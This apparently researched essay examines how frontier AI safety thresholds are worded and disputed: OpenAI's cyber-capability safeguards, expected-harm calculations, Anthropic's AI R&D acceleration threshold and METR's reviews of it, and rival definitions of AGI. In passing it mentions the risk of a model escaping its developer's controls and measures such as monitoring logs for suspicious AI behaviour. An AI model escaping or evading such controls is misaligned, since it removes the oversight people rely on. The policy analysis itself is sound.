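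Both readings arose from the layout of the OpenAI framework. The row for High cyber capability has one column for risks and another for safeguards. The risks column lists the risk that criminals could carry out more attacks and the risk that a model could escape OpenAI's controls. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears only in the second. The safeguards column lists protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use, without repeating that condition. OpenAI read each safeguard as answering a particular risk and applying only when that risk's condition is met, but the list can also be read as applying to every model in the row.

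Other parts of the document favour the critics. The entry on long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has High capability in any tracked area. The framework also lists a lack of autonomous ability as an argument the report may use. This suggests OpenAI should have written the report and argued in it that the model was not autonomous enough to be dangerous. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 framework, had already described cyber as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, though its summary was brief and may have left out a condition. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote after reading the documents that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

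Repeating five or six words in the second column would have removed this ambiguity, but it would not have ended the dispute, because OpenAI applied different standards of evidence to the two abilities. OpenAI treated the model as High for cyber capability because it could not rule that capability out. For autonomy, a company spokesperson said that the model "did not demonstrate" the ability, based on substitute tests and expert judgement, while OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the ability was absent.

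Long-range autonomy and cyber capability also overlap. The framework defines long-range autonomy partly as being able to carry out a serious attack without human direction, and a model can reach High cyber capability by automating such attacks from start to finish. OpenAI's system card describes the model's results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". If the company had applied its cyber standard to autonomy, it would have found it hard to justify leaving out the safeguards.

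California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. In July, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported new doubts about whether OpenAI had complied with the same safeguard. Axios reported that by August OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds.

### Replacing words with expected harm

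Some researchers would start by putting a number on acceptable risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how other industries do this. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe landing should be no more likely than one in a billion per flight-hour. An equivalent rule for AI might be that a model must not raise the chance of a given amount of criminal damage by more than a stated number of percentage points.

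A fixed limit on acceptable risk would give words like "severe" a definite meaning and make it harder for a company to decide what risk is acceptable after seeing the results. But estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, and a firm limit would reward companies for producing low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using the limit indirectly. A regulator or company decides how much risk is acceptable, works out which capabilities would push risk above that level, and sets capability thresholds there. Day-to-day decisions then depend mainly on the capability thresholds. They consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the acceptable level.

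In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues tried to carry out the middle step. For each type of attack they calculate

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They estimate the expected harm from each type of attack with and without AI, then add up the differences. Suppose criminals attempt one type of attack 10,000 times a year, 1 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 2 per cent, the expected harm rises to $300 million, so AI has added $200 million.

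The next step is to multiply the result by a factor for how the developer releases the model, which is 1 for open access through a public service. If checks on customers reduced the factor to 0.1, the $200 million would fall to $20 million. Letting anyone download the model could push the factor above 1, because users could remove its protections. This method puts Google DeepMind's kind of threshold and OpenAI's in the same unit, and shows why a model may be acceptable under restricted access but not if anyone can download it.

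For cyberattacks as a whole, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They find that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would need its exposure limited to about 1.5 per cent of what it would be with public access to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that public release would add roughly $67 billion in harm a year. Even with the lowest estimate of cybercrime's cost, the added harm would be about $13 billion a year, still well above the limit.

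Most of the other inputs are the researchers' own assumptions, presented as illustrations. The $1 billion limit also fits the calculation poorly. It comes from California's law, which applies it to a single incident, while the model adds up losses over a whole year. A thousand thefts of $1 million each would reach the limit in the model, though none would be a catastrophe under the law.

### A floor for cyber risk and none for biology

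Because of these uncertainties, Anterola and colleagues base the proposed minimum threshold for cyber risk on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, not on the dollar figures. Safeguards would start when a model can complete all 32 steps with a fixed harness and a budget of 100 million tokens. No model released before 2026 had done so. GPT-5.5 then succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Higher thresholds would cover finding unknown flaws and breaking into well-defended systems.

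The rule has to specify a token budget, since performance keeps improving as models process more tokens. A model that never finishes with 100 million tokens might finish with more. The number of attempts matters just as much. To avoid relying on one lucky run, the proposal requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the proposal's method for calculating the interval, that happens whenever a model succeeds at least once, so the requirement adds no protection. A model with a true success rate of 5 per cent would cross the threshold 40 per cent of the time with 10 attempts and 92 per cent of the time with 50. Requiring the lower end to exceed some positive figure would help, but someone would then have to justify that figure, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

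Even so, outsiders with access to the model could run this test and would usually agree on the result. They would need an audit to verify a company's claims about its customer checks or monitoring. No authority can yet enforce a common minimum standard. S.B. 53 penalises a developer for departing from its own framework, but not for having a weaker framework than its competitors.

For biology, Anterola and colleagues applied the same formula and found too little evidence to support any number. Cyberattacks are easier to estimate, largely because they happen far more often. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, so researchers have some basis for estimating attempts, success rates and losses. They can also have a model attack a simulated network repeatedly and see whether it gets in. Mass-casualty biological attacks are extremely rare, and no one can safely rehearse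 one from beginning to end.

Suppose someone guesses that there will be one serious attempt every ten years, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success and a million deaths if it succeeds. The expected harm is 100 deaths a year. If each of the three guesses could be ten times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 100,000. Better laboratory trials would reduce the uncertainty about the chance of success, but not about how many people will try.

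## The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research includes a number, although nobody has found a defensible one for biological risk. The company treats the threshold as met when AI progress runs at double its earlier rate and automation is plausibly a large part of the cause. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had not reached that rate, and in November it announced that it had met the threshold. Between those announcements, METR reviewed the evidence and arrived at almost the same figure as the company, but people still disagreed about whether Anthropic had met the threshold.

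Anthropic watches for AI that can speed up AI research because faster research could make every other dangerous ability arrive sooner. Its policy covers automated research and development (R&D) in any field where rapid progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons. For now the company tests only for AI research, where it thinks models are strongest and their effect is easiest to assess.

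### From a junior researcher to a doubled rate

In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two levels. A model reached the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level AI research work, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the combined growth in computing power and in how efficiently developers use it. Because the lower level compares a model with a person, testers need an account of everything a junior researcher does. A model that wrote code faster than any graduate but missed the signs that an experiment had gone wrong would not reach the lower level, because it could not fully automate the work.

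The February 2026 rewrite kept a test of speed, namely whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers found this wording ambiguous. In April Anthropic specified that the test referred to the pace of progress in AI capabilities as a whole, not researchers' productivity, and described the change as a clarification that left the substance largely unchanged.

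The threshold's meaning changed considerably for anyone who had assumed it referred to productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if a line of code is worth as much as before and standard economic models apply, this increase means coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree. If Kwa is right, Anthropic had crossed the threshold, read as a measure of productivity, by early summer, when it still estimated that the rate of progress had less than doubled.

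Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since 8 July 2026, offers two ways to meet the threshold:

- Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
- The pace of AI progress has accelerated dramatically, for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research.

The first is far more demanding than the old lower level, because the model must replace the most senior researcher as well as the most junior. The dispute has been about the second, which Anthropic breaks into two conditions. The company must "observe or expect" progress in aggregate capabilities at twice both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that a substantial part of the doubling comes from automation,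 rather than from more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity, so that the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to pause development. Its plan for this level is to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work and have AI systems search the logs for threats and suspicious behaviour, assess alignment regularly, try harder internally to break its own safeguards, and produce risk reports with at least one outside reviewer. It had started the security projects by April 2026, before it considered the threshold met. The company therefore had less to lose by declaring the threshold met than if doing so had required it to stop development.

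### Why nine doubled is eighty-one

A footnote in version 3.4 works through an example of double the rate of progress. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before, and better methods make each unit of it three times as effective. The two gains multiply, so effective scale grows ninefold. Double the rate means fitting two such years into one:

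9 × 9 = 81

The footnote uses a logarithmic scale, so doubling the 9 to 18 would not double the speed. A year of 18-fold growth is only about 1.3 times as fast as a year of ninefold growth, because 9 raised to the power 1.3 is roughly 18. Specifying the scale removes one ambiguity in "twice as fast".

By the same arithmetic, the rate of progress and the productivity of researchers increase by different amounts. If computing power still grows threefold, methods have to improve 27-fold to reach the total of 81, which is three normal years of better methods (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that methods would need to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, and uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up.

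Researchers also need computing power to try out their ideas. Cotra uses a standard economic model and assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. A company then needs four times the labour to double that rate. Ideas also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, so labour has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra's guess for late 2026 is that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold.

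In the model, doubling productivity has the same effect as doubling labour, and methods would improve about 1.4 times as fast. If methods normally account for half of progress, as in the footnote, overall progress would be only 1.2 times as fast. The two meanings that readers found in February therefore describe substantially different thresholds.

### From February to November

On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, automating entry-level research. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". The company had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5, so the report no longer depended on whether a model had reached that level.

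By then, models were too capable for the automated tests, so Anthropic relied largely on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the survey among several kinds of non-public evidence behind the company's February risk report, along with internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. A survey this small can't establish much. Even if all 16 people had said the model could not do the job, about one in six of their colleagues might have thought it could.

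In May, METR publicly criticized the risk report for not adequately supporting its conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. It objected to the survey's size, the framing of its questions and its coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before being able to fully automate it.

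METR nonetheless accepted the conclusion, because its own evaluations since the release of Opus 4.6 had suggested that the model could not automate research in a key field, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. Based on the evidence in the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed.

Anthropic gave the next verdict in its August *Risk Report* (2026), which applied the July wording. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Claude was writing a large majority of the code the company merged, and the clearest internal evaluations no longer registered improvements. SiliconANGLE quotes the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before.

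METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration in that version was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

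The public and private statements are consistent, since a company can think a figure is probably below 2 and still find it plausible that it is higher. But a reader who saw only "not yet" would reasonably have inferred a wider margin below the threshold than Anthropic thought it had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models covered (those of 15 July) were low. It also found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". These findings are compatible because an early warning threshold should be crossed before the risk becomes high.

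According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's published estimates rose during the autumn from at least 1.5 in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in a later card for a Haiku model, still below the private estimate from August. On 2 November, in the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Three days later METR published a second document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The team held some fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, hiring and AI use, but did not try the unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025,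 though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

Cotra compared this result with Anthropic's policy and concluded on 6 November that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted material. On 10 November Anthropic amended its filing to announce that it had met the threshold. The company explained that it was relying on its overall pace and its expectations for future models, not on observations of its current ones. Cotra had reached the same conclusion from progress that METR had already measured.

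### Sorting the disagreement

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) collects the results. The last column below converts each multiple into yearly growth in effective scale. The conversion starts from the footnote's example of ninefold growth and assumes that the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective scale.

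| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate | Growth in a year, from a ninefold baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold | 2 | 81 times |
| One indicator in Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 | 76 times |
| AECI since October 2025, main analysis | 1.9 | 65 times |
| Its 95 per cent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 27 to 470 times |
| AECI under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 | 11 to 585 times |
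| The same calculation with models from all developers | 1.4 | 22 times |
| Figures that would not have surprised METR | 1.3 to 3 | 17 to 729 times |

Measurement error alone would keep the dispute open. If we treat the confidence interval as a rough spread of probabilities around 1.9, there is about a 40 per cent chance that the true multiple is at least 2. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't account for the choice of which models to include, and METR thought that most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is therefore far too small to settle the dispute.

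#### The baseline period

Whether the rate of progress has doubled depends on the baseline. The February wording used 2018 to 2024. The July wording gives no dates and defines the baseline as the fastest extended rate without significant AI contributions, while METR compared the past year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The choice matters because Epoch AI found that progress had already sped up on several measures in 2024, around the time developers released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If an index rose by 10 points a year before 2024, by 15 a year until October 2025 and by 30 a year since, the rate of progress would have doubled against the later baseline and tripled against the earlier one.

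Anthropic's policy uses the fastest rate as the baseline, which points to the later period unless AI was already contributing significantly to research in 2025. In that case, the period is ineligible, so the baseline falls and the threshold becomes easier to meet. METR raises an opposing complication, which is that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025 that could make the later increase look larger than it is.

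#### The index, and whose progress it measures

Like the benchmarks behind it, AECI is skewed towards tasks with checkable answers. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks for this reason, and Epoch AI cautions that work that is hard to verify may not have sped up as much. The policy refers to "aggregate capabilities", which presumably include the judgement to choose a worthwhile experiment. A doubling on AECI is therefore good evidence that progress in some capabilities has accelerated, but weaker evidence that it has in all of them.

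When METR included models from all developers, the multiple fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The policy's phrase "AI aggregate capabilities" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the capabilities of Anthropic's models or those of the whole field. Anthropic seems to mean its own models, since it refers to "our overall rate of progress" in the filing. A reader who took the phrase to cover the whole field could cite 1.4 and conclude that the threshold was still some way off.

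#### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It judged that factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. It called that share substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share either, and one person METR interviewed thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

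Even if people agreed that AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration, they could disagree about whether the threshold had been crossed. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate, the acceleration is 0.9 and AI's share of it is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times the old one. If the threshold required AI by itself to double progress, the total multiple would have to reach 2.25 at that share. Anthropic's wording requires less, only that automation plausibly explains a substantial part of a doubling that may have several causes.

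The polls in which staff estimated their own speed-up at about twelvefold do not help much here. Brinsa explains that people voted with emoji reactions in a chat channel, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. The figure is close to Cotra's estimate of tenfold, but it reflects how much faster people feel they work. Someone who sets up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still have to wait for computing power to run it.

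#### "Observe or expect"

These three words are the main reason the verdict could change within three months while the estimates moved so little. "Not yet by a factor of 2" describes a rate Anthropic had observed. A company that observes a rate of 1.9 but expects 2.2 by the spring satisfies the condition. In November Anthropic relied on the second half of the phrase, which had been in the policy since July.

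The policy doesn't say when the doubling must happen by or how likely the company must think it is. On a literal reading, someone who expects AI to double the pace of progress in 2030 already meets the condition to "expect double the rate of progress" today. Anthropic almost certainly didn't mean that, since many people in AI would have met the condition years ago. A phrase such as "within six months, with a probability of at least 50 per cent" would supply the missing date and probability, although outsiders would still have to take the company's word for what it expects.

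It makes sense to include expectations in a warning because the safeguards take time to build, but expectations are harder to verify. Observers can check an observed rate against past data, whereas two people can read the same data correctly and still make different forecasts.

#### One model or the whole company

The February verdict concerned a single model, Opus 4.6. The July threshold depends on the rate of progress across a series of models, so testing one model cannot show whether Anthropic has crossed it. Even an unimpressive model can continue a fast trend if it arrives soon enough after the previous one.

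Evaluators can also choose which models to include in the series. METR included models that Anthropic had never released, dating each from the day when most employees could use it. Mowshowitz says these additional models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He notes that with public releases alone, someone could argue that there was one jump, at the Mythos model, but no lasting change of pace. The newer internal models made a lasting change more plausible. Anthropic's policy requires the baseline to extend over at least three generations but sets no minimum length for the doubling itself, so it's unclear whether a single jump would count.

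#### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to disclose the redactions and whether they mattered to its findings, but it said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The published case for a doubling therefore rests mainly on AECI, not the evidence that convinced METR most.

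Full disclosure would let other researchers check the work, but would probably not produce agreement. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers remained significantly uncertain after seeing it. Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, responded that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

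### How much of the dispute is vagueness

Little of this disagreement is due to vagueness, because most of it would disappear if both sides had all the facts and agreed on what the words referred to. The cut-off of 2 is exact, and the footnote gives a scale for it. Whether the true multiple in October was 1.9 or 2.1 is a factual question that nobody could answer with confidence.

The conditions around the number still contain vague words. Which years may serve as a baseline depends on whether AI contributions were "significant", and they didn't become significant on any particular day. "Substantially" has borderline cases too. METR's estimate of 80 per cent for AI's share isn't one of them, but at 25 per cent the result would have depended heavily on how the word was read. The policy also sets two standards for the causal claim. One sentence requires reasons that "likely" relate to automation,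 and the next requires a "plausible" attribution. METR's estimate meets both, so the difference had no effect in 2026.

More of the trouble came from questions that the policy leaves open. Drafters could specify, in a line or two each, the baseline years, whose models count, how long the doubling must last, and how soon an expected doubling must occur. Resolving the doubts about AECI and the cause of the acceleration would require better evidence, not just clearer drafting.

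Even if the cut-off is exactly two, an acceleration of 1.97 is about as dangerous as one of 2.03, and a company that reports only which side it is on leaves out most of what it knows. METR's preference for "roughly two" amounts to reporting the estimate as well as which side of the cut-off it falls on. Anthropic's policy suggests that it might be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure and carry lighter duties, though where to set them is a separate problem.

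### The wording at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for AI research, but they measure different things. The table uses OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework.

| Threshold | What has to happen | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, acceleration | Progress doubles, or the company expects it to, with automation plausibly a substantial cause | Fastest extended rate without significant AI help |
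| OpenAI High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Those researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI Critical | A research agent outperforms human scientists, or a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time, for several months | Progress in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of AI makes progress substantially faster | Historical rates |
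| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | The team's cost |

OpenAI's High threshold is about the help researchers receive, which is close to the meaning Anthropic ruled out in April. Its Critical threshold is about speed. It sets the baseline at 2024 and requires the faster pace to last, two details that Anthropic leaves open. However, it depends on what counts as a generation of improvement. OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example, but companies choose when to give a model a new name, and the amount of improvement between names varies.

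If AI had doubled a laboratory's rate of progress since 2024 and, as Cotra's model would suggest, multiplied its researchers' effective labour several times, the laboratory would meet Anthropic's threshold. It would very probably also meet OpenAI's High threshold, since an assistant engineer for each researcher is less help than that. It would fall far short of the speed OpenAI requires for Critical. A rate five times the baseline would turn the footnote's ninefold growth into growth of about 59,000 times in a year. A doubling would surely count as "substantially" faster under Google DeepMind's wording, but it is much less clear whether a factor of 1.4, the figure METR obtained with models from all developers, would count.

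## Whether AGI has a boundary that can be drawn

An AGI threshold is harder to make precise than a threshold for AI research, which concerns a single quantity, the pace of progress. AGI involves many abilities, and people disagree about which ones matter and how to combine them.

For a long time this did no harm. Researchers adopted the term "AGI" in the early 2000s to distinguish their goal from the "narrow" systems of the day, each of which did one job, such as filtering spam. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, points out that systems were then so far from meeting any definition that nobody had to choose between them. If AI had improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimp and then a person, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Instead its abilities have improved unevenly. In 2025, on one set of tests adapted from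 psychology, GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. AI can therefore meet a definition that stresses mathematics years before it meets one that requires long-term memory.

### Five definitions and what they leave open

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objects that this contains a value judgement, because what counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. "Most" is also ambiguous without a unit of measurement. If AI outperformed people at 60 per cent of work tasks, but those tasks earned only 40 per cent of all wages, it would meet the definition by number of tasks but not by pay. Once AI does a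 job cheaply, that job may no longer be worth much, so the list of valuable work changes as AI improves. Some forecasters avoid this last problem by fixing the year. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) describes a version that requires AI to be able to automate more than 90 per cent of the jobs of 2025, whether or not employers adopt it.

A second definition from OpenAI, systems "generally smarter than humans", doesn't mention work. Johnson asks which humans the systems must be smarter than, at what, and with which tools.

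Google DeepMind's 2023 paper *Levels of AGI* replaces the single line with a grid. One axis is generality, or how wide a range of tasks a system can handle. The other is performance, which rises from "Emerging" through "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" to "Superhuman". A Competent system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, and an Expert one matches the top tenth. Aguilera Briones notes that the paper placed the language models of its time at Emerging, and that Competent is the level closest to what most people had meant by AGI. The percentiles make performance fairly exact, but generality remains imprecise because the paper describes what a suitable set of tests would look like without supplying one.

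*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from over a century of test results. The ten abilities are general knowledge, literacy, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, the storage of long-term memories, their retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. Each is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 counts as AGI. The paper describes the tasks and gives examples rather than setting a fixed exam, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people may arrive at different scores.

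François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns skills it was not prepared for, rather than as the sum of what it can already do. A system trained on every exam ever set might pass them all without being intelligent in this sense. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* similarly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The word "any" makes this definition very demanding, and "efficiently" has no precise meaning until a unit is chosen, as with "most" in OpenAI's charter.

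The last of the five is a list of ten tasks. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, and Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, drew it up for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. An ordinary person could do some of the tasks, such as following the plot of an unfamiliar film. Others require training, such as writing a persuasive legal brief without inventing cases. The list also includes writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel. According to AGI Society, which promotes research in the field, the two agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Very few people could manage eight, so a system might fall short and still be more capable than almost everyone. The cut-off of eight is exact, but somebody must still judge whether the system has succeeded at a task, since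 no test settles whether a novel deserves a Pulitzer.

### One set of scores, several verdicts

Hendrycks and colleagues published GPT-5's score on each ability, so we can see how much the overall score depends on the rule for combining them. In the order above, the ten scores are 90%, 100%, 100%, 70%, 40%, 0%, 40%, 40%, 60% and 30%. Their plain average is 57%. GPT-4, released two years earlier, averaged 27%.

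Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally but acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. Someone who wanted a research assistant might give half the total weight to knowledge, literacy and mathematics, while someone who wanted a long-term colleague might give half to the three kinds of memory. A third person might use the lowest score as the overall score, on the grounds that no strength makes up for a missing ability.

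Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats the plain average and the lowest score as two ends of a range. The formula is

score = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

where s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the plain average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down further. Near p = 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, and as p falls without limit the result approaches the lowest score.

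Suppose a contract took effect when a system reached 50.

| Rule for combining GPT-5's ten scores | Result | Reaches 50? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 57 | Yes |
| Half the weight on knowledge, literacy and mathematics | 68 | Yes |
| Half the weight on the three kinds of memory | 48 | No |
| Geometric mean, as Fourati calculates it | 16 | No |
| Lowest score decides | 0 | No |

Fourati's preferred measure averages the results from p = −1 to p = 1. GPT-5 scores 24 on this measure and GPT-4 scores 7, so GPT-5's score is more than three times as high, compared with about twice as high on the plain average.

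The figure of 16 depends heavily on how a zero score is handled. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, which should make its geometric mean zero, because a geometric mean multiplies the scores together. Fourati prevents this by replacing the zero with one millionth of full marks. A floor of 1 per cent, which is just as easy to defend, would raise the result to about 39. Rules of this kind are also extremely sensitive to the weakest ability. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0 to 30 and nothing else changed, its plain average would rise by 3 points, but its geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 54, past the cut-off.

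There are still arguments for a stricter rule. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 overall and zero for memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the full profile of scores alongside the total. Fourati argues that abilities depend on each other, as reasoning depends on working memory, so a serious gap in one limits the rest. But if the weakest ability decides, the answer depends on how finely the abilities are divided. GPT-5 scored 70 for on-the-spot reasoning, but zero on one of its five parts, adapting to an unstated rule. If the parts count separately, its reasoning is as bad as its memory. With a fine enough division, every person would also have a zero somewhere.

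People who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others, so different rules for combining abilities into one score rank people in much the same order. Psychologists can therefore mostly ignore the choice of rule. AI systems don't show this pattern, so a rule that works well for people won't necessarily work for them.

The cut-off that Hendrycks and colleagues chose avoids the problem. No score can exceed 100, so an average can reach 100 only if every ability does, whatever the weights. The same is true of the geometric mean and the lowest score, so the choice between these rules affects only how close a system appears to be to the cut-off. But the standard is very high, since Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100 represents someone who has mastered everything tested, not merely someone with a degree. Many well-educated adults, the people the definition refers to, would presumably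 fall short, so a system could equal them and still not count as AGI.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told journalists he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, posted without qualification that "AGI has arrived".

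Huang had made the same announcement in March, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* According to TechSpot, his evidence then was the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. Two announcements in six months, on different grounds, suggest that Huang had no fixed threshold in mind. Nvidia also has a financial interest in the claim. It sold the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra and invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). That interest is a reason to want the criterion in writing, though it doesn't make the claim false.

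Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". The business consultancy Forrester, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus is one of the 33 people who wrote *A Definition of AGI*, yet he answered Huang with the ten tasks from the bet. Forrester thinks several of those tasks describe superintelligence. The complaint is partly fair, though Astra would very probably also fail the definition Marcus helped write.

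Brockman's position is less clear. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman praised Alan Turing for replacing the undefined question of whether a machine is intelligent with a test that the machine could pass or fail. AGI Society found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, test or standard of evidence. The Next Web disagrees about Brockman, saying the definition in use was "generally smarter than humans". Even if that is right, readers can't use that definition to check the claim.

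OpenAI did not have a single view either. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay on a Chinese technology site, sets Brockman's answer beside two others from the same fortnight. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI was not quite there but would have an internal system worth calling AGI by the end of the year. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, estimated that the company was 80 per cent of the way there. Altman has also called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

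The strongest evidence for Astra came from ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games on which its score depended heavily on the harness. With OpenAI's adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The comparison group was roughly 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. ARC Prize had wrongly expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games.

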